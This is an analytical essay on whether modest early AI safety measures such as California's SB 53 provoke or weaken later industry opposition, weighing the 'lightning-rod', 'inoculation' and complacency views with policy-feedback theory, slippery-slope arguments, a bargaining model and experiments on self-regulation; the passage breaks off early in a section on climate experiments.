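# Do modest early AI safety measures provoke later opposition or weaken it?

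## The question, the two views and what each predicts

Since 2023 governments have adopted a handful of measures meant to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. Many of these measures are small. They require a company to make a public promise, publish a document or report an accident, and otherwise let it carry on as before. People who want stronger rules to follow disagree about whether the small ones help. Some think that any adopted rule gives opponents a target and a reason to organize (the lightning-rod view). Others think that a narrow rule makes oversight normal and leaves opponents less to attack (the inoculation view). Whether small measures are worth having at all is a broader question.

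California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, shows why it is hard to settle the question from a law's text. In *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) called the bill more modest than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Albergotti wrote that AI companies still opposed it as the first step down a slippery slope, and that the White House saw it as another reason to block state AI rules. Two days before the article appeared, however, Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, had endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and its rivals already followed.

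OpenAI (2025) expressed the fear that a modest first measure will grow into a heavy burden in an August letter to Governor Newsom, which warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) looked like a simple requirement to check that building projects did not harm the environment, but it went on to make housing much harder to build.

Anthropic and OpenAI could both have been right, because Anthropic was judging the duties in the bill and OpenAI was judging what such duties might grow into. A company that expects a law to expand has reason to fight it even if complying costs almost nothing in the first year, so low compliance costs do not by themselves prevent opposition.

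### Terms and cases

A *modest win* is an adopted measure that places little burden on its targets and mostly requires disclosure, reporting or a public promise. SB 53 is an example. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections.

A *transparency law* makes companies publish or report what they do, without requiring approval or setting a safety standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), groups New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with SB 53 among state bills centered on published safety frameworks. A modest win need not be a transparency law, since it can be a voluntary promise, and a transparency law with heavy penalties might not be modest.

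*Counter-mobilization* is organized action by opponents to undo a measure or block later ones, through money, lobbying, lawsuits or rival bills. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network is a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

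*Preemption* means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the American version as the idea that Congress should replace state AI laws with national standards, and notes that the Senate defeated one attempt to restrict the states in July 2025. Preemption can be pure counter-mobilization if Congress wipes out state laws and puts nothing in their place, but it can also be a concession made in exchange for a national rule.

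Three cases from AI policy can test the two views. In 2023 and 2024, leading developers made non-binding safety promises to governments, some at international summits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Lawfare that the people who first approached him about AI safety worried about relying on such promises.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is far broader than anything in the United States and imposes duties on many high-risk uses of AI as well as on general-purpose models. Because both kinds of duty are in one statute, researchers can compare how opponents treated each.

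SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as each law's thresholds define them. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch, according to The New Republic. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against SB 1047.

### The lightning-rod view

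Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about the political strategy of AI safety, made a detailed case for this view. In his February 2025 post *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he warned safety advocates against taking "politically poisoned wins".

The argument starts from a change in the politics. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed expert briefings, which safety advocates could provide along with their own recommendations. By 2025 politicians thought they understood it, and they could quickly look up which side any expert had taken over SB 1047. Voters told pollsters they approved of safety rules but did not rank AI safety among the issues important to them. The cause was linked closely enough to Democrats to suffer when Republicans won, yet Democrats showed no sign of campaigning on it. That left quiet bipartisan lawmaking, which works only for policies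 that carry little political risk for either party, and safety policy had become risky. Leicht added the premise that rules made outside the main centers of AI power would hardly affect how the technology turned out. On this view, a small win adds little safety and does lasting damage to the cause's reputation.

Leicht had three kinds of measure in mind. The first was getting as much as possible out of existing agreements and laws that safety advocates had influenced, in Europe and elsewhere. The second was US state legislation, whether broad AI bills or another fight on the scale of SB 1047. The third was opportunistic alliances, for instance with industries that feared automation or environmentalists who opposed data centers.

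He predicted that opponents would keep a record of the safety movement's supposed harms. If an unpopular clause in a large state bill drove three start-ups away, they would blame the movement. In the next big fight over regulation, they would fill their slides with old headlines about those harms. Each entry would also make it harder for advocates to present themselves as having changed.

This argument is mostly about association. Safety provisions suffer when they share a bill with somebody else's unpopular clause, so the argument fits large bills better than short disclosure laws, which contain few such clauses. Extending it to modest wins requires assuming that opponents will find something to ridicule in almost any text, or that they will fight over precedent whatever the text contains. Leicht's own premise about quiet lawmaking weighs against that extension, since neither party has much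 reason to make a public issue of a measure that imposes little burden. Others did apply the prediction to SB 53 itself. Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* suggested that California, by acting first, could make a bipartisan national agreement harder to reach.

An earlier essay, Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), provides a basis for the argument but also complicates it. Leicht wrote that SB 1047 had left "a galvanized opposition". Its critics had largely kept up their resistance even after the bill's supporters made concessions, and next time they would already know each other and know which attacks worked. But SB 1047 never became law. If a failed proposal is enough to build a lasting opposition, then the opposition doesn't depend on adoption, and advocates who have already had the fight can't avoid it by giving up the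 law. The essay also contains a point in favor of small steps. Leicht praised the government AI Safety Institutes, small expert bodies that test models, because setting them up had provoked much less resistance than binding regulation. They ran into trouble mainly where governments had tied them to more contested policies.

Leicht's position has since changed. In September 2025, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* called transparency rules and whistleblower protections "low-hanging fruit" and applied the warning about handing opponents ammunition to plans for a mass movement. The change is clearer in a March 2026 post, *Press Play To Continue*, which sets out Leicht's favored plan in three steps. The first is overlapping rules on transparency, safety reporting and whistleblowing at the state, federal and international levels, which he thought was "going pretty well". The second is a market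 for independent assessors, and the third is narrow interventions wherever the assessors find gaps.

In 2026 Leicht still fears lasting damage, but from proposals to pause AI development, such as the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centers. Moderates could easily show that they were not against technology by condemning that idea, and two Democratic senators attacked it within hours. Leicht does not call this a change of mind, but in 2025 he saw too little reward in state legislation to justify the political risk, and he now recommends state transparency rules. That puts him closer to the inoculation view on modest wins.

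### The inoculation view

The case for inoculation begins with the ease of compliance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies what the big companies already claimed to do, so the law does more to hold companies to the same standard than to create new duties. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, similarly told the news service NOTUS, in a story carried by the Times of San Diego, that the biggest developers believed the documents they already had were largely what the law required. A company in that position has little to gain from campaigning for repeal.

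A firm may even benefit if the law stays in place. Anthropic argued that without a mandate, developers under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A firm that plans to keep publishing anyway would prefer that its rivals have to publish too.

Brookings expected SB 53 to make transparency reports and risk assessments so routine in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions that start-ups the law doesn't cover might adopt them voluntarily. It also expected the law to become a template for federal and international rules, because companies are unlikely to run different safety practices in different states. By February 2026, Wiener was telling a Washington conference that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

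Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the center-right American Enterprise Institute, expressed the hopeful view of SB 53 when he told NOTUS that it might become a "minimum viable product", the software term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to release. He was referring to a limited consensus, between the pro-industry and pro-regulation wings of the Democratic Party. There is some evidence for this, since Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, both critics of SB 1047, grudgingly described SB 53 as an improvement. But Rinehart also said that the law was potentially the maximum that could win agreement at the time. If SB 53 was both the least that one wing would accept and the most that the other would allow, its passage is evidence of where the two could agree in 2025, but not much evidence about whether the next agreement will be easier.

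A more basic problem with this evidence is that opponents who leave a law alone because it changes almost nothing have not necessarily accepted oversight, and they may fight just as hard when a costly rule arrives. Most of these judgments also date from the months around the signing, which was too early to see a long-run effect. Chilson said it would be hard to know how the law "cuts politically" in the long term.

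### The complacency effect

Both views are about how opponents react, but a small measure can also weaken demand among people who wanted more. This complacency effect occurs when the public or lawmakers conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem. Demand for a larger step then falls, and that step fails even if nobody organizes against it.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West raised this worry about AI in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (June 2025). All three work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew to ban police use of the technology, several companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it. Washington State eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and stakeholder engagement but did not ban police use.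 Brennan and her co-authors feared that Congress would do something similar for AI by requiring basic disclosures and forbidding the states to go further.

Shakeel Hashim (October 2026) raised the same worry in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, which criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim wrote that the window for AI policy looked wide open and that a weak bill could "slam it shut".

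The view that modest measures weaken later opposition combines two mechanisms that need different evidence. The first is psychological, in that people see that a law exists and stop asking for more. The second is legal, in that a federal statute that sets a low standard and bars states from exceeding it would block stronger state rules even if demand for them never dropped. The facial recognition case does not quite establish the psychological mechanism, because it shows companies backing a weak law in place of a ban, not that the law made people stop wanting the ban. There is also at least one case of the reverse, since by Wiener's account the weakness of the voluntary pledges helped start the push for legislation.

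### What each view predicts

The three possibilities differ on four points that an outsider can observe.

| What to observe | Lightning-rod view | Inoculation view | Complacency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When opposition rises | After adoption, above the level the bill had already drawn | Before adoption, then it falls | Before adoption, then it falls |
| Which rules opponents attack | Narrow rules as well as broad ones | Mainly broad or costly rules | Mainly rules stronger than the adopted one, which they call sufficient |
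| Whether later, stronger rules pass | Harder, because opponents are better organized | Easier | Harder, because fewer people press for them |
| What regulated companies do | Fight the rule or try to override it | Accept or defend it | Defend it, as a reason to go no further |

Inoculation and complacency look almost identical for the first year or two, because under both, opposition fades and companies speak well of the law. The difference shows only when somebody proposes a stronger rule, so an advocate cannot tell from early calm after a modest win which of the two is happening. For the same reason, company support is weak evidence unless one also knows how the company treats the next bill. As inoculation predicts, Anthropic listed ways to build on SB 53 when it endorsed the bill, including more detailed disclosure of safety tests and power for regulators to update the rules. Hashim complains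 that a year later the company was promoting something much weaker than an existing rival bill.

Comparing opposition before and after a law is signed can also mislead. Companies and their lobbyists read bills long before the signature, and those that fear a first step will act while they can still prevent it. Leading the Future launched about a month before Newsom signed SB 53. A before-and-after comparison would treat the group's $100 million as unrelated to the law, though part of it may have been a response to laws its backers expected.

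### The counterfactual problem

A law's effect on opposition is the difference between the opposition that followed it and the opposition that would have arisen without it. Nobody can observe what American AI politics would have looked like in 2026 if California had passed no AI safety law.

The federal executive order against state AI laws shows how much this matters. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) noted that the order came once it was clear that SB 53 and a weakened RAISE Act would become law, which looks like backlash, but also that it followed failed attempts to get preemption through Congress. The Senate had voted down one of those attempts before Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have started the campaign for preemption. It may have sped the campaign up or given it a better example to point to, but the dates alone don't show by how much. In its letter, OpenAI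 also complained of some 1,000 state bills in that year alone, so SB 53 was not the only possible provocation.

The draft Great American AI Act, released in 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, fits both views. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection from frontier developers, and it would restrict state rules for three years. Someone who holds the inoculation view can read the requirements as Congress copying California, while someone who holds the lightning rod view can read the restriction on state rules as Congress moving to override California. Brennan and her colleagues could fairly say they had warned about this bargain.

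Outside events also move opposition up and down. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. If opposition to safety rules softened after that spring, Mythos would explain it at least as well as two uneventful quarters under SB 53. Elections will not settle this. Leicht expected AI to be too minor an issue in the 2026 midterms for the results to reveal much about it, and gave the example of Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in a crowded New York primary. Leicht thought Bores would probably lose on base rates alone, which would give the super PAC a visible win whether or not it had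 caused the loss.

Comparing narrow laws with broad ones is also difficult because legislators choose how narrow to be with their opponents in mind. SB 53 is modest partly because SB 1047 met an industry backlash and a veto. If SB 53 then met less opposition, that may be partly because it required less and partly because the earlier fight had shown Wiener what the industry would tolerate. Laws that pass also tend to be those whose opponents were weaker or had already won concessions, so a study of adopted measures alone will tend to find less opposition than small measures generally provoke.

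Randomized experiments avoid most of this, since a researcher can tell one group about a small measure and not tell another. But these experiments measure what individuals say in a survey, which may be a poor guide to how a company or trade association spends its money.

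## Theory: why a small rule can raise or lower opposition

A company deciding whether to fight a small rule has to guess how the rule will affect later politics. Political scientists call such effects policy feedback, and they usually trace the idea to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". For the next half century, few political scientists studied these effects, focusing instead on how politics produced laws.

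*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed research on how policies affect later politics and divided the effects into two broad kinds. A policy gives people resources and incentives, and it also changes how they understand the issue. Pensions for American Civil War veterans had the first kind of effect. After Congress made the early pensions more generous, veterans organized to demand better ones. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union and helped build a powerful labor movement.

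The policies in these examples gained supporters, but Pierson also included one that created opponents. American regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s applied to companies in many industries at once. According to the political scientist David Vogel, whose work Pierson drew on, this made executives more aware of their shared interests. They founded or revived organizations to represent business as a whole, such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

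An AI transparency law doesn't look much like either case. If it makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, everyone benefits but nobody notices, so no group resembling the veterans will form to defend it. It also covers only a few companies, so most American businesses have no direct reason to unite against it. The feedback from such a law might be weak in both directions. Pierson's review is not a strong basis for predicting feedback in either direction, since he called the evidence on interest groups illustrative and said that nobody yet knew how common these effects were.

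### When a policy provokes backlash

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has developed a theory of hostile feedback. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) defines backlash as mobilization against a policy, during or after its enactment, that weakens the policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to take root and expand. Mobilization can meet this definition without winning repeal. It can also start before a bill becomes law, so the definition covers companies that fight a bill because of what it might become.

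In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik named three features of a policy that provoke backlash: imposing losses, overreaching, and challenging arrangements to which people are strongly attached. A rule can have the last feature even if it imposes only a small burden. In the 1970s the US government required new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the driver had buckled up. Complying took drivers very little effort, but the rule interfered with a daily habit, and consumers revolted. A law that makes a few AI companies publish documents doesn't interfere with the public's daily habits, so a similar revolt seems unlikely. Any opposition will probably come from organized interests and politicians.

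SoRelle (2025), in a review of *Countermobilization*, explains that in Patashnik's theory a lasting backlash needs means and opportunities as well as motives. People must believe that the policy has substantially changed costs or benefits to their disadvantage. They must also have the money and organization to keep fighting, and somewhere to fight. The American system gives them such opportunities, because a group that loses in one place can look for sympathetic policymakers in another.

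The largest AI companies and their investors can afford a long campaign against regulation, and if they lose in Sacramento, they can still turn to Congress, the White House and the courts. A modest rule can do little to change these means and opportunities, so if it reduces opposition, it has to do so by weakening their motive.

Some policies weaken their opponents by reducing the resources they can use in politics. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, studied state laws that conservative networks promoted against public sector unions. The laws led to large and lasting falls in the unions' membership and revenue, and public employees participated less in politics afterwards. A disclosure requirement would not weaken an AI company this way, because the company can publish its safety framework and still fund a campaign against the next bill.

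SoRelle thinks Patashnik's definition of backlash may be too broad. Theories of interest-group politics already predict that people who face concentrated costs will organize, and it is unclear what calling this backlash adds. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for cases where a group feels it is losing status. If that is right, much of what AI companies do about safety bills is plain lobbying, better explained by what firms expect to gain and lose than by resentment. Resentment may still matter for voters and politicians who come to see AI rules as the other side's project.

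### Polarization, and what the newspaper count can show

Early research on feedback mostly described programs that gained support after they passed. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), Patashnik argues that this reflected the period after the Second World War, when party competition was less intense and many Republicans accepted an active federal government at home. Conservatives did not try to repeal Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, by contrast, faced ten years of attacks.

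Patashnik gives three reasons for the change. The first is polarization. When majorities are thin and the parties disagree about nearly everything, the opposing party has a strong incentive to rally people against a new law, whatever it contains. The second is cultural change that some groups find threatening. The third is the growth of government, which has given people more policies to object to and encouraged business and conservative groups to organize. Policies also look less permanent when control of Washington keeps changing hands, so the losers have more reason to keep fighting.

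To measure the trend, Patashnik coded 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that were about domestic policy and used the word "backlash". The five highest years were all in the 1960s and 2010s: 1964 (171 articles), 1966 (131), 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). The subject matter changed more than the volume. In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, and by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and much else. The great majority of the backlashes were conservative.

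This count supports the claim that backlash has spread to new areas of policy, but it provides little evidence about modest rules. Patashnik calls it a rough indicator. It counts articles, so one long fight can add dozens to the total, and it depends on how readily journalists used the word "backlash". It also omits every law that passed and met no resistance, so it can't show what share of policies provoked a backlash or whether that share was lower for cheap policies than for expensive ones.

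Patashnik's book does look at some policies that drew no backlash. SoRelle lists three: air traffic control, the bailout of savings and loan associations, and changes that let people with a drug felony on their record receive welfare. The bailout is the most surprising, because the later Wall Street bailouts set off a populist backlash. Both put public money behind failing financial firms, so the type of policy can't explain the difference by itself. Three chosen cases can't show how often policies avoid backlash, but they count against the strongest version of the lightning-rod view, which holds that opponents will attack anything.

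In the 2019 article, Patashnik advises advocates of redistribution and of policies that serve the general public on how to prevent backlash. The beneficiaries of these policies are often too scattered to defend them. Some of the advice, such as relying on taxes that people barely notice, doesn't apply to AI. Other parts apply fairly well. Patashnik recommends that advocates judge the risk of backlash while they are still designing a policy, avoid threatening a group's identity or status, divide the interests of their opponents and win the support of some partisan opponents. Patashnik promises only that this can "load the dice", since nobody can neutralize the opposition completely.

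Patashnik suggests making a program more progressive after it has become embedded, which amounts to starting with a mild rule and strengthening it later. This is good advice unless opponents expect the stronger rule, in which case the mildness of the first one gives them no reason to relax their opposition.

### Why opponents fight cheap rules

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), explains when that suspicion makes sense. Someone who doesn't mind decision A but strongly opposes decision B faces a slippery slope whenever A materially increases the chance that *other people* will bring about B. This holds even if a clear line separates the two decisions, because other voters may still choose to cross it.

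Volokh's main example is a disclosure rule. He asks whether gun registration could lead to gun confiscation, and thinks it would most plausibly do so by making confiscation easier. Without a register, the government would have to search every home, which would be expensive, unpopular and unconstitutional. With one, it would know which homes to search and might have legal grounds to do so. This could happen without anyone changing their mind about guns. Confiscation did follow registration in England, Australia and New York City, though Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

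He gives a made-up example of how votes could divide over police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the expense, and that a change in the law needs about 55% support. A proposal for the full system gets only 42% and fails, but one for the limited system gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, so all of the 60% vote for it and it passes. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition have helped bring about the outcome they liked least.

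A transparency law could work the same way. It gives the government information about what companies are doing and gives officials practice reading safety reports. Both would make a stricter rule easier to write and enforce, and a company could reasonably foresee this.

A small law can also build support for stricter ones by changing people's attitudes. Most voters have no time to study a technical subject, and some will take a law's existence as evidence that regulation is needed. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where people have weak opinions and the subject seems to call for experts, which describes AI safety fairly well. He also describes an "enforcement need", in which some people who would rather have no law will vote to toughen an existing one because they can't bear to see it flouted. A company that broke its own published safety framework might lose these people's support.

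Small changes also attract little attention. Voters ignore them or defer to people who seem informed, and politicians who want to look moderate avoid fighting publicly over minor issues. A series of small steps can therefore go further than people would have accepted in one step. A law can also change how many people are on each side. If mandatory safety courses deter people from buying handguns, there will eventually be fewer gun owners to vote against a handgun ban. An AI reporting law is more likely to add supporters than to reduce the number of opponents, because it creates work for auditors and compliance staff who would profit from a broader law.

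The last route is political momentum. Legislators don't know exactly how powerful a movement is, so they look at whether it has been winning. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a modest gun control measure, in 1991, its supporters celebrated mainly because the National Rifle Association had lost. In a 1993 editorial that Volokh quotes, the New York Times argued that the details of gun legislation mattered less than the momentum. This gave opponents good reason to ignore the details too.

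Volokh therefore suggests a rule of thumb for opponents who can't study every bill. They can presume against even minor proposals from a group that also wants major ones, unless the proposal is clearly very good. He admits that this looks like an *ad hominem* fallacy, but thinks it may be rational for people with limited time. He adds that if a proposal is too small to achieve its supporters' stated goals, opponents should suspect that a larger one will follow. This reasoning applies to people who say that AI might kill everyone but ask only for a published document.

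A rule that most people would like on its own merits may fail because some of them fear what it might lead to. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. He adds that such slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully informed and had settled views, and everyone preferred the compromise to the opposite extreme. A small step can also make a large one less likely, and blocking the small step can backfire if the public becomes angry that nothing has been done. Volokh describes these effects as possibilities and calls for empirical research, which he expected to be hard.

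### Why firms accept weak rules

A company that might face an angry public has a reason to concede something early. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this idea. In the model, consumers who want regulation must spend money and effort on organizing and lobbying, so they campaign only if they expect to gain more than they spend. A firm can therefore voluntarily restrain itself just enough that the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth campaigning for. Consumers get some of what they wanted, and the firm avoids a stricter rule.

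The article tests one part of this with data on releases of toxic chemicals. The economists used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases where membership was higher. This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat, but it does not show that people then stopped asking for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* examines that step directly with experiments.

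The model depends on the other side not having organized yet. An advocacy group with staff, donors and a draft bill has already done most of the work of entering politics, so a small concession will do less to keep it out. By the time California passed SB 53, AI safety advocates had already campaigned for SB 1047. A concession that might have kept them from organizing in 2022 would probably not have stopped them in 2025, although it could still have satisfied legislators or voters who had followed the issue less closely.

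Some companies will not want to concede. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, explained firms' choices in environmental politics by whether a policy would help or hurt them and how much regulatory pressure they perceived. A firm that expects to lose and sees little pressure can oppose the policy. If it expects to lose but believes some regulation is coming anyway, it does better to hedge by working for a version it can accept. A firm that expects to gain has a reason to support the policy.

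This would explain why an industry often splits. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of when firms back climate rules, describes such a split over the 2009 US cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Alcoa had long advocated effective climate policy, while its competitor Noranda Aluminum lobbied against the bill and publicly threatened to move to Mexico. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of divisions within business over climate policy, applies similar reasoning to whole coalitions. Business opposes a policy as a bloc when the costs are widespread, the policy doesn't look inevitable, and firms' peers press them to resist.

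Companies that expect a first rule to make further rules more likely have a reason to fight it before it passes. Once it has passed, the same belief gives them a reason to stop fighting and start bargaining, since regulation now looks permanent. A modest rule could therefore meet fierce resistance in the legislature and much less afterwards, even if companies' beliefs stay the same. The inoculation view predicts the same timing, but here opposition falls because companies are resigned to regulation, and they may reconsider when an election makes it look avoidable again.

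A firm's owners also affect whether it opposes a rule. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, found that the US firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more. Climate policy imposes costs now in return for later gains, which those investors won't wait for. Accepting a cheap rule today to avoid an expensive one in five years is a similar trade, so companies with impatient investors might be less likely to make it. But impatience could also make a company worry less that a small rule will lead to stricter ones. The climate result doesn't show which effect would matter more for a rule that costs almost nothing.

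### Today's policy as tomorrow's starting point

The arguments so far concern how opponents should react to a given small rule. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) examines when reformers should propose a small rule at all, and when their opponents should propose one first.

In their model, policies are points on a line, and each player's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and that player's preferred point. One player proposes a policy, which becomes law unless the other vetoes it. A veto leaves the existing policy, or status quo, in force. An election may then replace one or both players, and the game is played once more with the current policy as the status quo. At the start, nobody knows who will hold power in the second round.

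In an illustrative example, the status quo is at +1, a centrist veto player's ideal is 0, and a radical proposer wants to move policy far into negative territory. The centrist will accept anything at least as close to 0 as the status quo is, so the radical can get −1 today. The radical then stays in power, and the next veto player is a progressive whose ideal is −2. If policy is still at +1, the progressive is three points from the ideal and will accept anything down to −5. If policy has already moved to −1, the progressive is only one point away and will go no further than −3. The early reform makes the progressive less dissatisfied with current policy and so less willing to accept a larger reform.

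The early win can also help the other side. Suppose the election brings in a reactionary proposer and a conservative veto player whose ideal is +2. The conservative will accept policies up to +3 if policy starts at +1, but up to +5 if it starts at −1, which is farther from that ideal. This illustrates the lightning-rod view, because the first reform helps its opponents win the support they need for a bigger reversal.

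A third possibility is that the next proposer and veto player want to move policy in opposite directions. Neither can change it without the other's agreement, so the policy they inherit stays in place.

The main result from these cases is that a proposer has reason to hold back when the next proposer and veto player are likely to agree, whether for reform or against it, and to press ahead when they are likely to be deadlocked. Buisseret and Bernhardt also show that an opponent of reform will sometimes propose more of it than a radical would. In the example, a reactionary who fears a radical and a progressive in the next round can move policy from +1 to 0 now so that later reform stops at −4 instead of −5. They illustrate this with the Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a British Conservative government gave the vote to part of the working class. One historian they cite thinks the Act delayed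 further reform for nearly 20 years.

To support the radical's side, they cite the American climate bill of 2009, which some environmentalists opposed. These environmentalists expected the complacency effect before the vote. A coalition called TheClean.org asked how anyone would mobilize the public for the next steps after the president had signed a "landmark" law with great fanfare.

The model suggests that AI safety advocates who expect years of deadlock should take a modest win now, since it will probably last and they would be giving up little. Those who expect a sympathetic government soon have more reason to wait, depending on how likely that government is and how much they care about the years before it. The model leaves out spending and organization-building, and in its basic version the veto player thinks only about the present. A veto player who looks ahead may reject policies that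 a shortsighted one would accept, or accept policies that a shortsighted one would reject. The model is more useful for judging when to propose a small rule than for predicting how hard a company will fight it.

### What an opponent has at stake

A simple formula puts the fear of a successor and the hope of avoiding one on the same scale. An opponent's stake in a rule is the rule's own cost, plus the change it makes to the chance of a stronger rule multiplied by that stronger rule's cost:

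stake = *c* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *C*

Here *c* is the cost of the small rule and *C* the cost of the stronger one. The chance of the stronger rule is *p*₀ if the small rule fails and *p*₁ if it passes. A positive stake is a reason to oppose the small rule, and a negative stake is a reason to support it.

Suppose the small rule would cost a company $5 million and the stronger one would cost it $2 billion. If passing the small rule would raise the chance of the stronger one from 20% to 30%, the company's stake is $5 million plus 10% of $2 billion, or $205 million, so it should fight hard against a rule it could easily afford. If the small rule would instead satisfy people and lower the chance from 20% to 15%, the stake is $5 million minus 5% of $2 billion, or minus $95 million. The company should then support the rule and be willing to spend money to get it passed.

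Low cost alone therefore doesn't determine whether a modest rule will meet opposition. In this example, a fall of just a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of the stronger rule would offset the small rule's entire $5 million cost. Even if the small rule cost ten times as much, the company's choice in each case would stay the same, with a stake of $250 million in the first and minus $50 million in the second. Sponsors who trim a bill's fines and paperwork are reducing the smallest number in the formula. This may still help, but mainly if it persuades opponents that the sponsors will stop there.

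Two companies with identical costs can also take opposite sides because they make different guesses about politics. When OpenAI warned that SB 53 might grow as California's environmental review law had, it was making a claim about *p*₁. Costs may also differ between companies. A company that already does most of what a stronger rule would demand has a low *C*, so it has less reason to worry about precedents.

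How much a company will spend depends on both its stake and how much a campaign would change the small rule's chance of passing. If a campaign would reduce that chance by five percentage points, a company with $205 million at stake should pay no more than about $10 million for it. It may pay less, hoping other companies will pay instead. The formula works only if companies can estimate probabilities that nobody really knows. It also leaves out ideology, so it doesn't apply to a politician who opposes AI rules on principle or because the other party likes them.

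Still, it shows why praising a rule as a first step invites attack, since the praise tells opponents that *p*₁ is high. But supporters need to hear the same thing, or they may conclude that the job is done and stop campaigning. A sponsor can't easily tell the two groups different things, because company lobbyists read advocacy groups' newsletters.

Promising to stop at A doesn't solve this, since one legislature can't bind the next. Volokh suggests that people can more safely accept A if a constitutional limit rules out B, or if A is part of a trade in which each side wins something, so that neither appears to be on a winning streak. The federal bargain that Brennan and her colleagues feared, with basic disclosure rules in return for limits on the states, would combine a trade with a partial guarantee.

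## Experiments on whether small steps weaken demand for larger ones

A company that restrains itself to head off a law is counting on the people who wanted the law to lose interest. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University, reports experiments testing whether voluntary environmental programs, in which firms limit their own behavior without a legal requirement, changed how much people wanted the government to regulate.

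The experiments tested voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

The result for activists is surprising because the model by Maxwell and colleagues implies that a concession should have little effect on people who have already organized. The activists in this study, whom the researchers reached with help from the conservation group Audubon, presumably had. Perhaps a voluntary program also changes how much people think remains to be done, which would affect experienced campaigners as much as newcomers. The result for officials matters because an official who loses interest can let a rule die without the public noticing.

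If the finding carries over to AI, a safety pledge that every leading developer signs should weaken demand for legislation more than a pledge with holdouts. The effect of a statute such as SB 53 is less clear. It binds every company it covers, so it could reassure people more than a partial pledge would, but those who want the government in charge may take a first law as proof that lawmakers can pass more.

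Few researchers had asked whether companies' voluntary action changes what voters want from the government. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes the Stanford work as a notable exception.

A fall in demand can also be reasonable, since a law has less left to achieve if a voluntary program has already removed much of the pollution. It is more worrying when demand falls because people overestimate what the small step achieves. Two sets of climate experiments come closer to testing for that.

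### Energy saving at home

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), the political scientist Seth Werfel found that reminding people in Japan of what they had already done to save energy made them less willing to support a higher carbon tax. He attributed this to a feeling that people had made enough progress.

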